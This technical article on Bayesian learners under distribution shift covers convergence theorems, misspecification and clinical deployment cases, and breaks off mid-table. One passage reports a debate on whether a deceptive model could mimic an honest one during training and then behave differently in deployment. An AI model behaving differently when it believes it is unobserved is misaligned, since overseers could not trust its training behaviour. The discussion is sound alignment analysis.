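# Bayesian learners when deployment conditions differ from training

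## Bayesian learning and the ways deployment can differ from training

Bayesian learning uses the rules of probability to make predictions from data. A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses about the process that produces the data and gives each one a probability. It revises those probabilities as data arrive, and it predicts by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses that remain plausible. The method is attractive in machine learning because each prediction comes with a measure of uncertainty, which matters to a hospital deciding whether to act on a prediction. That measure depends on assumptions, and the one that fails most often in practice is that conditions in deployment will match those in training.

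### Learning from coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown chance θ of landing heads. Each value of θ between 0 and 1 is one hypothesis, and together they make up the hypothesis class. The prior is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data; a uniform prior treats all values of θ alike. The likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the observed data D, which for a sequence of n flips with r heads is θ^r (1 − θ)^(n − r). Bayes' rule combines the two:

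p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after updating. The denominator p(D) is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The learner forecasts the next flip by averaging over all values of θ, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than picking one value. This average is called the predictive distribution. With a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads after r heads in n flips is (r + 1)/(n + 2), as if the learner had seen one extra head and one extra tail beforehand. The probability is 1/2 with no data, 1/5 after three tails, and 0.6996 after 700 heads in 1,000 flips.

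The usual alternative is to keep only the hypothesis with the highest posterior density, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Here that is r/n, so after three tails the MAP forecast of heads is zero. Ordinary neural-network training comes close to this. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains that if the training loss is the negative logarithm of the posterior, the parameter setting that minimises it is the MAP estimate. The prior then appears as a penalty added to the loss, often on large weights.

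KL divergence puts a price on a wrong forecast. If data come from a distribution p and the forecasts come from q, it is the average log-likelihood lost per observation:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. Forecasting 0.5 for a coin whose true chance is 0.7 adds 0.082 nats of loss per flip. Over 100 flips this adds up to about 8 nats, so the true hypothesis typically gives the sequence a probability thousands of times higher than the 0.5 forecast does. If q gives zero probability to something that can happen, the loss is infinite. The MAP forecast after three tails has this defect, unlike the averaged forecast of 1/5.

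The width of the posterior represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. In the coin example, the posterior's standard deviation is 0.16 after three tails and 0.014 after the thousand flips. Even someone who knew θ exactly could not predict the next flip, and this remaining uncertainty is noise. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, caution that this division is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as noise under one model and as epistemic uncertainty under another.

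Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model can lose calibration while it still ranks cases well, so checking only its ranking can miss the loss. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a non-Bayesian model on emergency visits to an Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. A standard measure of how well it ranked patients by chance of admission rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875. But its calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, also rose, from 0.012 to 0.047, and its forecast of beds needed went from almost exact to wrong by about seven beds a day.

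### What can change between training and deployment

Most learners predict an output y from an input x: whether a patient will deteriorate, say, from the patient's readings. The predictive distribution is then p(y | x, D), the average of each hypothesis's forecast for that x. The joint distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of input and output occurs, and there are two equivalent ways to write it:

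p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the first form suits problems of predicting effects from causes, and the second suits predicting causes from effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. Each form separates a factor that may change from one that may stay the same, and the common shifts get their names from this separation.

*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, a design for a bedside monitoring system, includes an example of each. Its model is trained on intensive-care records from a Boston hospital and is intended for use at another site.

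| Shift | Stays the same | Changes | At the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | p(y given x) | p(x) | A specialist cardiac centre receives patients with higher levels of a blood marker of heart strain |
| Label shift | p(x given y) | p(y) | Deterioration may be more or less common than the 4.4% of five-minute windows recorded in Boston |
| Conditional shift | no factor need stay the same | p(y given x) | Doctors intervene earlier, so patients with the same readings deteriorate less often |

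Conditional shift, also called concept shift or concept drift, here means a change in p(y | x) that updating the label frequencies p(y) does not account for. This restriction is needed because label shift also changes p(y | x). Suppose a test detects 90% of cases of a disease and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. If 10% of people have the disease, someone who tests positive has a 67% chance of having it. If only 1% have it, that chance falls to 15%. The test itself has not changed, and anyone who knows the new disease rate can calculate the new probability.

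Shifts are easy to misclassify. The monitoring paper predicts that the cardiac centre's patients will receive higher risk scores without a matching rise in deterioration, and classifies this as covariate shift. If p(y | x) were the same at both sites and the model had learned it accurately, more patients with worrying readings would mean more patients deteriorating, and the scores would be right. If scores rise without a matching rise in deterioration, either the model was wrong about patients with high readings or p(y | x) changed as well.

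Real deployments usually combine these shifts. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than five million patients on their risk of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. The score comes from a logistic regression with coefficients from 2016 data. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) tracked it through to 2021 in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*. Nineteen of its inputs shifted markedly, mostly after the pandemic began, and the outcome rate fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among patients in the top tenth by score, the share who died or were hospitalized fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

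The lower outcome rate accounts for nearly all of that drop. The score flags a tenth of patients every year, and it caught about 48% of true cases at both ends of the period, so when there were fewer cases, a larger share of the flagged patients were false alarms. These figures would look much the same under label shift or conditional shift. It was label shift if the outcome rate fell while p(x | y) stayed the same, but conditional shift if the pandemic kept equally sick patients out of hospital.

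The ambiguity is worse without outcomes from the deployment site. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) reported in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that when COVID-19 arrived, the share of patients setting off a widely used sepsis alarm rose from 9% to 21% within weeks. The hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) explains that without deployment labels, no amount of data can distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Tasche (2026) adds in *Factorizable joint shift revisited* that the missing labels cannot be meaningfully predicted without some assumption about the shift. He studies a broader assumption that allows covariate and label shift together, but even under that assumption,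 the deployment inputs alone do not determine a unique shift. Somebody who knows the setting has to decide which factor to treat as stable and justify that choice.

### Whether the truth is among the hypotheses

Shift is a relation between two sets of data. Whether the hypothesis class contains the process that generates them is a separate question. If it does, the setting is realizable, or well-specified; if not, the model is misspecified. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that form part of the world they reason about, describes realizability as the true environment having "at least *some* probability in the prior". The coin example distinguishes three situations that people often confuse.

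In the simplest case, someone repeatedly flips a coin whose chance of heads is always 0.7. The learner's hypothesis class includes that value, and the flips give evidence about it, so the posterior narrows around it. Convergence theorems mostly describe this case.

Now suppose the outcome might depend on which face is up before the toss. Hypothesis A is that the chance of heads is 0.7 whichever face is up. Hypothesis B is that it is 0.7 from heads-up and 0.3 from tails-up. Every training flip starts heads-up, so A and B assign the same likelihood to anything the learner could see, and the likelihoods cancel:

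p(A | D) / p(B | D) = p(A) / p(B)

Even a million flips leave the odds between the two hypotheses where the prior put them. One of the hypotheses may be true, but the forecast for a tails-up flip still depends on the prior. With even odds, it is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. Moving such a learner to tails-up flips is a pure covariate shift. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that if some deployment inputs lie in a region with no training data, and nothing constrains the outputs there, no learner that relies on the training data alone can guarantee a low error. This problem also arises in practice with neural networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training procedures that can return many predictors with equally good test scores but very different behaviour in deployment, with examples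 from medical imaging, language processing and genomics.

The last situation is misspecification, where no hypothesis in the learner's class is true. This happens if a machine produces heads and tails in strict alternation but every hypothesis in the original class treats the flips as independent. The posterior still narrows around 1/2, and the learner keeps forecasting 50% for flips that are easy to predict. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per flip, and more data will not reduce it. Its forecasts are still calibrated, since half the flips land heads. *Embedded Agency* lists worse outcomes for other misspecified learners: posteriors that oscillate forever, probabilities that lose calibration, and bad estimates of hidden quantities.

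Posterior width can reveal one of these problems but not the other. While the starting face is unresolved, A and B both keep their weight but give different predictions for tails-up flips, so a learner that has kept both will show epistemic uncertainty there. The alternating machine produces no such disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg describe epistemic uncertainty as vanishing with infinite data, which is right for the fixed coin but not for the starting face. For the alternating machine, it can vanish without the problem being solved.

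Conditional shift can turn a well-specified model into a misspecified one. Suppose a learner sees 700 heads in 1,000 flips, and then someone swaps the coin for one with a 0.4 chance of heads. The learner's hypothesis class includes both 0.7 and 0.4, but no hypothesis allows for a swap. After 100 flips of the new coin, 40 of them heads, the learner still forecasts a 0.67 chance of heads.

### Approximating the posterior of a large network

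For the coin, Bayes' rule takes a line of algebra. For a neural network, each hypothesis is a setting of all the weights, and computing p(D) means averaging the likelihood over every possible setting. A grid of 100 values covers θ well enough, but ten parameters at the same resolution need 10^20 grid points. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks have thousands to billions of parameters. The posterior also lacks a convenient shape that would allow a shortcut, because it has many separate peaks and the weights depend on one another in nonlinear ways. Finding one peak is much easier, since p(D) is the same for every setting and drops out of the comparison. This is why the MAP estimate and methods that start from it are popular.

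Four approximations recur in the literature:

- Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves through the space of weights as a ball rolls over a landscape, with the most probable settings in the valleys. Over a long enough run, the places it visits form a sample from the posterior.
- Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, often independent Gaussians for each weight, and adjusts it to minimise the KL divergence from the posterior, as *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) summarises.
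- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the MAP estimate, wide where the posterior is flat and narrow where it curves sharply.
- A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, commonly five, with different random starting weights.

Sampling long required far more computation than the alternatives. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) used hundreds of specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on modern networks, and *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) measured about a hundred times more arithmetic for it than for variational inference. In *Position*, Sommer and Rügamer (2026) argue that sampling no longer requires so much computation. They report that newer samplers, given a good starting point, take roughly as long as the initial training, and they collect results for 11 million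 to 218 million sampled parameters. They also point out that a deep ensemble is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases, however well it predicts. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that independent sampling runs agreed on networks of about a million weights, but it warns that a run can appear to have converged long before it has.

Another approach is to train one network on many simulated datasets until its output approximates the predictive distribution, without computing the posterior.

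### What someone deploying such a learner has to ask

The usual evidence for trusting a model is its score on held-out data. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI after deployment, objects that such tests estimate performance under conditions like those of the test data, and that hospitals rarely keep those conditions fixed. A deployer therefore has further questions to answer, roughly in this order:

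1. What does the learner's guarantee promise, and on which inputs? A theorem about average error on training-like data may have no bearing on the new site.
2. If none of the hypotheses is true, which will the posterior settle on, and would it have settled elsewhere had the training inputs looked like the deployment inputs?
3. Which factor of the joint distribution will change? If someone can name it and measure the change in advance, a correction may be available.
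4. Where will the learner meet inputs on which the training data left rival hypotheses standing? The prior decides the forecast there.
5. Does the approximation preserve the disagreement among those hypotheses, or has it kept only one of them? For a network that imitates Bayesian inference, do its outputs still match the real calculation on datasets unlike the simulated ones?
6. What would reveal a mismatch once the system is running, and how long would the necessary outcomes take to arrive?
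7. If conditions keep changing, how fast should old data lose their weight?
8. What should the system do in the meantime: act on its forecast, act more cautiously, or hand the case to a person?

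## Reading a convergence guarantee

Several well-known theorems establish that Bayesian learners converge on the truth, and people often cite them as a reason to trust the method. Before relying on such a theorem, a deployer should check whose probabilities "almost surely" refers to, since they are often the learner's own. The deployer should also check whether the theorem limits how long convergence can take, since a proof of convergence alone does not.

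### Convergence by the learner's own lights

Take a learner that watches an endless stream of zeros and ones and wants to know whether some statement H about the whole stream is true, for instance that the long-run share of ones exceeds one half. Its prior P covers all possible streams, and after n observations it gives H the posterior probability P(H | x1…xn). The mathematician Joseph Doob proved that

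P( as n grows, P(H | x1…xn) → 1 if H is true, and → 0 if H is false ) = 1

*Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) lists the conditions for convergence: the stream must determine whether H is true, and the prior must be countably additive. Countable additivity means that for any infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Paul Lévy's upward theorem of 1937 also covers numerical quantities. If the stream determines a quantity's value, and the quantity has a finite average size under the prior, the learner's estimates converge to the true value, again with prior probability one.

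The outer P in the formula is the learner's prior, which severely limits the result. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives the example of someone who starts out certain that a coin's chance of heads is one in three. Doob's theorem holds for this person, who expects streams with one-third heads and would forecast those correctly. If the coin's real chance of heads is 0.7, the stream will almost certainly belong to a set that the prior gave probability zero, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, accepts that the theorem gives no external guarantee. She sees its value in ruling out one kind of scepticism, since anyone who holds coherent probabilities must expect to learn from experience.

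The condition that the stream must settle H also excludes many hypotheses. Belot imagines a coin that may be a nickel, a dime or a quarter, and is biased two-thirds towards either heads or tails. A learner can work out the bias from the tosses, but not the denomination. Similarly, if every flip starts heads-up, the learner can't work out whether the coin's outcome depends on its starting face. If tails-up flips appear later, Doob's theorem applies again, but the learner learns about the dependence from those flips, after the shift.

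David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related theorem in 1962 about two learners who see the same data. As *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) describes the setting, the learners may disagree about almost everything, provided they agree on which events have probability zero. Their disagreement after n observations is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, including events in the distant future. Both learners are certain that this difference will shrink to zero as n grows.

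The result is more useful when the true process replaces one of the learners. Blackwell and Dubins's proof then needs agreement in only one direction: whatever the learner considers impossible must really be impossible. If so, the learner's forecasts merge with the true probabilities with probability one under the true process, not merely under the prior. A learner that gives the true process any positive weight meets this condition, because it gives positive probability to everything that process can produce.

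### A bound on the total loss

Merging is still a statement about the limit. Ray Solomonoff found a bound on the loss along the way for a prior over all computable processes, and Marcus Hutter later extended it to other classes of hypotheses. The proof takes a few lines. Let each hypothesis h_i assign a probability to every finite stream, and let w_i be its prior weight. The learner's own probability for a stream is the weighted average

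M(x1…xn) = Σ w_i h_i(x1…xn)

Suppose the true process μ is one of the hypotheses, with weight w. No term in the sum is negative, so dropping all the others can only make it smaller:

M(x1…xn) ≥ w μ(x1…xn)

ln( μ(x1…xn) / M(x1…xn) ) ≤ ln(1/w)

The probability of a stream is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per prediction. Averaged over the streams that μ generates, each term becomes the expected KL divergence between the true forecast and the learner's. The total expected loss is therefore at most ln(1/w), however long the stream is.

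If the truth has prior weight 2^-20, about one in a million, the learner's total expected excess log loss is at most 20 ln 2, or 13.9 nats. Forecasting 0.5 for a coin whose true chance of heads is 0.7 adds 0.082 nats, so the learner can expect to make at most about 168 forecasts that bad, however long it runs. Halving the truth's prior weight raises the bound by only 0.69 nats.

The logarithmic bound depends on averaging over hypotheses. Michael Cohen makes this point in the discussion under his 2021 post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, which concerns a Bayesian learner that imitates a human demonstrator. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses, and each of the 999 false ones makes a single mistake, all at different times. At each step only one hypothesis is wrong, so a learner that averages puts most of its probability on the right answer, and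 its losses over the whole sequence add up to ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. A learner that follows a single top-ranked hypothesis could happen to follow the one about to fail each time, and so be wrong 999 times. Ordinary network training resembles this second method, called maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, so the logarithmic bound does not automatically carry over to it.

Even with the logarithm, the bound can be too loose to use. One commenter on Cohen's post guessed that a correct model of a human demonstrator would have prior weight below 2^(−10^14), which puts the allowance at about 70 trillion nats. Cohen replied that early data would quickly eliminate most of the wrong models. After that, in his view, the true model's weight should matter only relative to the weights of rivals that still predict well.

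### When the loss falls

The derivation does not determine when the loss occurs. Suppose two deterministic hypotheses, A and B, make identical predictions about a million training examples and opposite predictions about the first case in deployment. A is true and has prior weight 1/1000, while B has the remaining 999/1000. As with the starting-face coin, training leaves the odds of A to B unchanged at 1 to 999.

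The learner predicts every training case perfectly. On the first deployed case, it gives the true outcome a probability of 1/1000, so its loss is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, which is all the loss the theorem allows in total. If the learner then sees the outcome, it drops B and makes no further mistakes. The theorem has held exactly, and the average loss over all predictions so far is 0.000007 nats.

The bound also holds from any later point in the stream, with the truth's posterior weight at that point in place of w. Informative data raise that weight and reduce the remaining allowance. In the example, the training data were uninformative about the one question that mattered, so a million examples left the allowance unchanged. A deployer would like to know the truth's posterior weight at the time of deployment, but it cannot be determined from training loss.

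Agreement between learners does not reveal it either. Suppose a second learner gives A and B equal weight. Both learners make identical forecasts throughout training and meet Blackwell and Dubins's condition. But before they observe the first outcome in deployment, their probabilities for it differ by 0.499.

The theorem also assumes that the learner receives each outcome and updates before the next prediction. Many deployed models are frozen or receive outcomes months late. If A and B disagree about 100 deployed cases and the learner gets no feedback, it makes the same 6.9-nat error on each, for a total of 690 nats. The bound still holds for a joint forecast of all 100 outcomes, but a hospital that acts on one patient at a time does not use one.

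### Which shifts the bound covers

The derivation requires hypotheses that describe the whole stream, including any shift, and positive weight on the true one. The stream doesn't have to look the same throughout. Suppose a learner gives weight one in a million to the hypothesis that a coin has a 0.7 chance of heads for 1,000 flips and 0.4 afterwards, and the rest to the hypothesis that it stays at 0.7. If the switch happens, each later flip favours the first hypothesis by 0.19 nats on average. After about 72 of these flips, the two hypotheses have about equal weight, and the total expected loss never exceeds ln(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Without the switch hypothesis, the learner would keep losing 0.19 nats per flip indefinitely. Nobody knows in advance when a real switch will happen, but a prior can spread its weight over many possible times.

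If the hypotheses describe only p(y | x) and don't model the inputs, the derivation works for any sequence of inputs. The bound therefore formally applies to covariate shift, provided the true p(y | x) has positive weight and covers the new inputs. This offers limited reassurance, because two hypotheses may well differ only on kinds of input absent from training, in which case training can't distinguish them. The bound holds under label shift or conditional shift only if some hypothesis with positive weight includes the change in p(y | x).

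Commenters on Cohen's post debated how much to infer from "positive weight". Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, had proposed training a model on environments sampled from a prior. She argued that this involved no distribution shift, because realizability made the real environment one more sample from the same prior. In her view, a model could not behave well in training and badly in deployment if it could not tell the two apart.

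Another commenter doubted that anyone could build a competitive system that couldn't tell training from deployment. This commenter took realizability to mean only that the truth has non-zero prior probability, which helps little if a deceptive model has a higher prior and behaves identically during training. The commenter thought a deceptive model might well have a higher prior, because priors tend to favour simplicity. An honest model has to encode the whole intended goal, whereas a deceptive one can have almost any simple goal and still choose to behave well during training.

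Kosoy replied that in a Bayesian setting, realizability means more than that the hypothesis class contains the true environment. The bounds scale with the true environment's prior probability, so one can reason as if that environment had been drawn from the prior. The other commenter agreed that the difficulty was then in that assumption, and questioned whether it would hold in practice.

The example of A and B shows how far apart the two readings are. If the world really draws its hypothesis from the prior, A is true one time in a thousand, and the expected total loss is

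(1/1000) ln 1000 + (999/1000) ln(1000/999) ≈ 0.008 nats

If A is simply true, the loss is 6.9 nats. Kosoy's conclusion follows on the first reading. To rely on it, a deployer needs reason to believe that the prior's weights match how often such environments occur. Data on which A and B agree cannot provide that reason.

### Weight everywhere can still fail

A uniform prior over a coin's chance of heads gives no single value positive weight, so w is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite. The learner still does well, because it gives weight to values near the truth. Let B now stand for the set of hypotheses that lose at most ε nats per observation to the truth. The same argument, keeping the whole of B instead of one hypothesis, gives

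total expected loss over n observations ≤ ln( 1 / P(B) ) + nε

The average loss per observation over a long stream is therefore at most about ε, for every ε whose set B has positive prior probability. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 and a uniform prior, the expected total loss over 1,000 flips is about 2.8 nats, and it grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of flips.

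This suggests spreading the prior over the whole space of hypotheses, so that every neighbourhood of every hypothesis has positive probability. Statisticians call this full support. David Freedman proved in 1963 that this works when each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die. In that case, the posterior converges to the truth if and only if every neighbourhood of the truth has positive prior probability.

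The rule breaks down when there are infinitely many outcomes, as this example shows. Each observation is the number of flips a fair coin takes to land heads, so outcome k has probability 2^-k. The prior puts half its weight on a false hypothesis, that the coin has a 1/4 chance of heads, and spreads the other half over truncated copies of the truth. Copy k keeps the true relative probabilities of outcomes 1 to k but rules out larger ones. Its weight is proportional to e^(−4^k), which shrinks extremely fast. As k grows, the copies' probabilities for each outcome approach the true ones, so the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth defined by closeness on each outcome.

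Each new record outcome eliminates all the copies that stop short of it. After 1,000 observations, the largest outcome is typically about 10, and the surviving copies have a combined prior weight of roughly e^(−1,000,000). The rival fits worse than the truth by 0.288 nats per observation, so its likelihood is lower by a factor of about e^288. That factor is far too small to offset the copies' tiny prior weight, so the posterior settles on the rival. The learner then loses 0.288 nats per observation forever, even though the data distribution never shifts.

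Belot reports stronger general results from Freedman. For any two hypotheses, some prior has the first in its support but makes the learner converge on the second when the first is true. Good priors for this problem exist, but in a topological sense most priors have full support and fail for most truths. These results are consistent with Doob's theorem, because the set of hypotheses at which a prior fails always has probability zero under that prior.

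Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that a posterior can fail to converge to the truth even in ordinary statistical tasks. In their example, a fixed quantity is measured repeatedly, the distribution of the errors is unknown, and the learner uses a standard kind of prior over error distributions. For some quite well-behaved error distributions, the posterior for the quantity keeps swinging between two wrong values, however many measurements are taken.

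In 1965, Lorraine Schwartz published sufficient conditions for convergence when observations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The first is that, for every ε above zero, the hypotheses within ε nats of the truth in KL divergence must together have positive prior probability. The truncated copies don't help meet this condition, because each gives probability zero to outcomes that do occur. Its KL divergence from the truth is therefore infinite, however closely it matches on small outcomes. The second condition is that there must be statistical tests that can tell the truth from hypotheses outside the neighbourhood of interest, with error rates that fall exponentially as data accumulate. The first condition keeps the total likelihood of hypotheses near the truth from shrinking too fast, and the second makes the total likelihood of those outside the neighbourhood shrink faster.

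The claim that a flexible model "puts weight on every function" depends on which hypotheses count as close to a given function. A hypothesis can match the truth on almost every common case and still assign zero probability to a rare case that matters.

### Certainty of success

Belot uses Doob's theorem to object that Bayesian rationality requires a kind of arrogance. Suppose a learner watches a binary stream and must judge whether it is periodic. Any finite opening is consistent with both answers, because the stream could go on to repeat forever or not. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the learner has seen so far, some continuation would bring its probability of "periodic" to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.

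An adversary can prevent any learner of this kind from converging. Suppose half the prior weight goes to fair coin flips and half to a list of the periodic streams, with each stream weighted a tenth as much as the one before. The adversary lowers the probability of "periodic" by choosing bits that rule out the most likely remaining periodic stream. Each such bit cuts the total weight on periodic streams by a factor of at least nine, but cuts the weight on coin flips by a factor of only two. The adversary then raises the probability again by following one remaining periodic stream for a while, because that stream keeps its weight while the weight on coin flips halves with each bit. By alternating, the adversary can make the learner switch between favoring "periodic" and favoring coin flips forever.

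Belot proves that an open-minded learner fails on typical streams, in the topological sense that the streams on which it succeeds form a meagre set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many thin sets, and a set of streams is thin if any finite opening can be extended so that no further continuation lies in the set. He grants that non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical streams. He objects that the Bayesian must assign probability zero to failure, even after reading the proof. Philip Dawid's theorem that Bayesians expect to be calibrated attracts the same objection.

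Much of the debate is about whether topological typicality should determine how confident anyone is. Cisewski and colleagues point out that the streams whose share of ones converges to 1/2 form a meagre set. A rule against giving probability one to a meagre set would therefore forbid the ordinary belief that a fair coin lands heads half the time in the long run. A stricter rule that gives every meagre set probability zero would require learners to be certain that the share of ones swings for ever between 0 and 1. Cisewski and colleagues propose judging modesty by whether learners with different priors can resolve their disagreements through shared evidence, as Blackwell and Dubins's theorem allows.

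Nielsen and Stewart (2019), in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, think this reply answers a demand that Belot never made. On their reading, he wants modesty to be permissible, and it is enough for his argument that a reasonable person might sometimes give failure a positive probability. They are still sympathetic to the view that topology doesn't matter to rational belief, and they say that nobody has yet explained why it should guide confidence. This seems the weakest point in Belot's case. His adversary is a real worry for a system that faces one, but the topological size of the set of streams that cause failure does not show how often a deployed system will meet one.

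Zaffora Blando summarises two other replies, both of which change the Bayesian framework. Simon Huttegger proposes a formalism that does not distinguish between events that only infinitely many observations could tell apart. Brian Weatherson recommends imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's opinion with a set of priors instead of a single prior.

Elga (2016), in *Bayesian Humility*, drops countable additivity. His example, as Cisewski and colleagues reconstruct it, resembles distribution shift from the learner's point of view. A coin has a 1/10 chance of heads up to some change point and 9/10 afterwards, or the other way round. The learner is certain that the change will come but gives probability zero to its coming at any particular flip. Countable additivity rules this out, since the zeros would have to add up to one. Without it, a learner that sees 10% heads for a long time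 becomes nearly certain that the long-run share will be 90%. If the share stays at 10% for ever, the learner converges on a falsehood, and it gives such failures positive probability in advance.

Cisewski and colleagues deny that this is humility. At every stage the learner is certain that the change still lies ahead, so it expects its current opinion to prove right. They also offer a variant in which the coin is fair until the change point and then moves to 1/10 or 9/10. No finite run of flips favours either future, so the learner's probability for each stays at one half forever. They concede that this learner is not certain of converging, but consider it unreasonable because it can never learn when the change happens.

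Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's approach. They prove that uncountably many finitely additive priors give positive probability to every topologically typical failure set. Such a prior can also match any familiar prior on all events that finitely many observations can settle.

Gong and colleagues object that modesty of this sort does not change what the learner does. They mix an ordinary prior, with weight y, and an unusual one, with weight 1 − y, that gives probability one to every typical set. They then consider the hypothesis that the share of ones swings forever between 0 and 1. On every stream except one, the learner becomes certain that the hypothesis is false, including on the streams where it is true. Before seeing any data, it gave probability 1 − y to being misled in this way. But once it is certain, it cannot tell whether it is mistaken, and it makes the same decisions as a learner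 that never considered the possibility. For a deployer, this is the more practical point in the exchange, because a general admission that the model might be wrong is useful only if it changes some forecast or action.

Zaffora Blando asks instead how many learning problems Belot's charge affects. She keeps countable additivity and classifies problems by the complexity of the quantity to be estimated. The most important distinction is whether the quantity is continuous, meaning that finitely many observations always suffice to determine it to any desired accuracy. For several classes of continuous or nearly continuous quantities, a Bayesian learner succeeds on topologically typical streams as well as with probability one. But every sufficiently complex class contains problems on which success is atypical.

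Most questions about a deployment are at the easy end of this scale. For example, whether a model will make fewer than 500 errors in its next 10,000 cases depends on finitely many observations. Gong and colleagues note that for such questions the posterior reaches the truth on every possible stream of observations. However, it may not do so until all 10,000 outcomes are known, and the decision to deploy has to be made before any of them are.

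## Working out what the posterior settles on when every hypothesis is wrong

Most convergence theorems assume that the prior gives positive weight to the truth or to hypotheses very close to it. Real models rarely meet that condition. The posterior usually narrows anyway, and the hypothesis it narrows around depends on which inputs the training data contained. Covariate shift is therefore much more dangerous when the model is wrong.

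### Why covariate shift spares a correct model

Let θ stand for the parameters of p(y | x) and φ for the parameters of p(x). If the prior treats the two as independent, the posterior splits into separate factors:

p(θ, φ | D) ∝ [ p(θ) Π p(y_i | x_i, θ) ] × [ p(φ) Π p(x_i | φ) ]

Only the first bracket contains θ, so learning more about the distribution of inputs cannot change the learner's beliefs about θ. *Training on Test Data with Bayesian Adaptation for Covariate Shift* (2021) points out that unlabelled inputs are then useless for inferring θ, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that a new test input does not change the posterior.

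If the model is correct, the true θ gives the right p(y | x) at every input, so it is the best hypothesis whichever inputs the training data contain. The inputs affect only how fast the learner finds it. Suppose y is x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the learner fits quadratic curves to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 100 observations, its posterior standard deviation for the height of the curve is about 0.015 at x = 0.5 and 0.30 at x = 2, reflecting its greater uncertainty far from the training inputs. After 10,000 observations from the same range, the standard deviation at x = 2 falls to 0.03, and the posterior there is centred close to the true value, 4.

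Both papers treat the indifference as a drawback and drop the independence assumption. The 2021 paper links θ to the input distribution so that unlabelled deployment inputs can update a classifier. The 2025 paper makes the prior over θ depend on the new input, which widens the forecast for inputs unlike the training data. Each change requires justifying a new assumption about how inputs and outputs are related.

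The reassuring argument also requires that the training inputs can distinguish between the hypotheses and that one of the hypotheses is true. The coin flips that all started heads-up did not meet the first condition.

### The closest hypothesis depends on the training inputs

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens without one. Each observation changes the log odds between two hypotheses, h1 and h2, by the difference in their log-likelihoods. On average, that change is

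KL(p, h2) − KL(p, h1)

where p is the true process. If h1 is closer to the truth, the log odds in its favour grow in proportion to the number of observations, and any fixed prior advantage for h2 eventually disappears. Under suitable conditions, the posterior therefore puts nearly all its weight on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended this result to models with infinitely many parameters.

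For a model of p(y | x), the divergence is an average over inputs, and the inputs in question are the training inputs:

KL(θ) = average over x from p_train(x) of KL( p(y | x), p(y | x, θ) )

A correct hypothesis has zero divergence from the truth at every input, so its average divergence is zero under any distribution of inputs. A wrong hypothesis may be close to the truth at some inputs and far from it at others, so its average divergence and its rank among wrong hypotheses depend on how often each input occurs.

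Take a learner that fits straight lines with Gaussian noise when the truth is y = x², with no noise at all. The line closest to the truth is the one with the smallest mean squared error on the training inputs. If those are uniform on [0, 1], its slope is

Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

and its intercept is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. The mean squared error that remains is 1/180, so the residual standard deviation is 0.075. At x = 2 the line x − 1/6 gives 1.83. The truth is 4, so the forecast is wrong by 29 of the model's own standard deviations.

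Other training inputs lead to other lines:

| Training inputs, uniform on | Line the posterior settles on | Residual standard deviation | Forecast at x = 2 (truth: 4) | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
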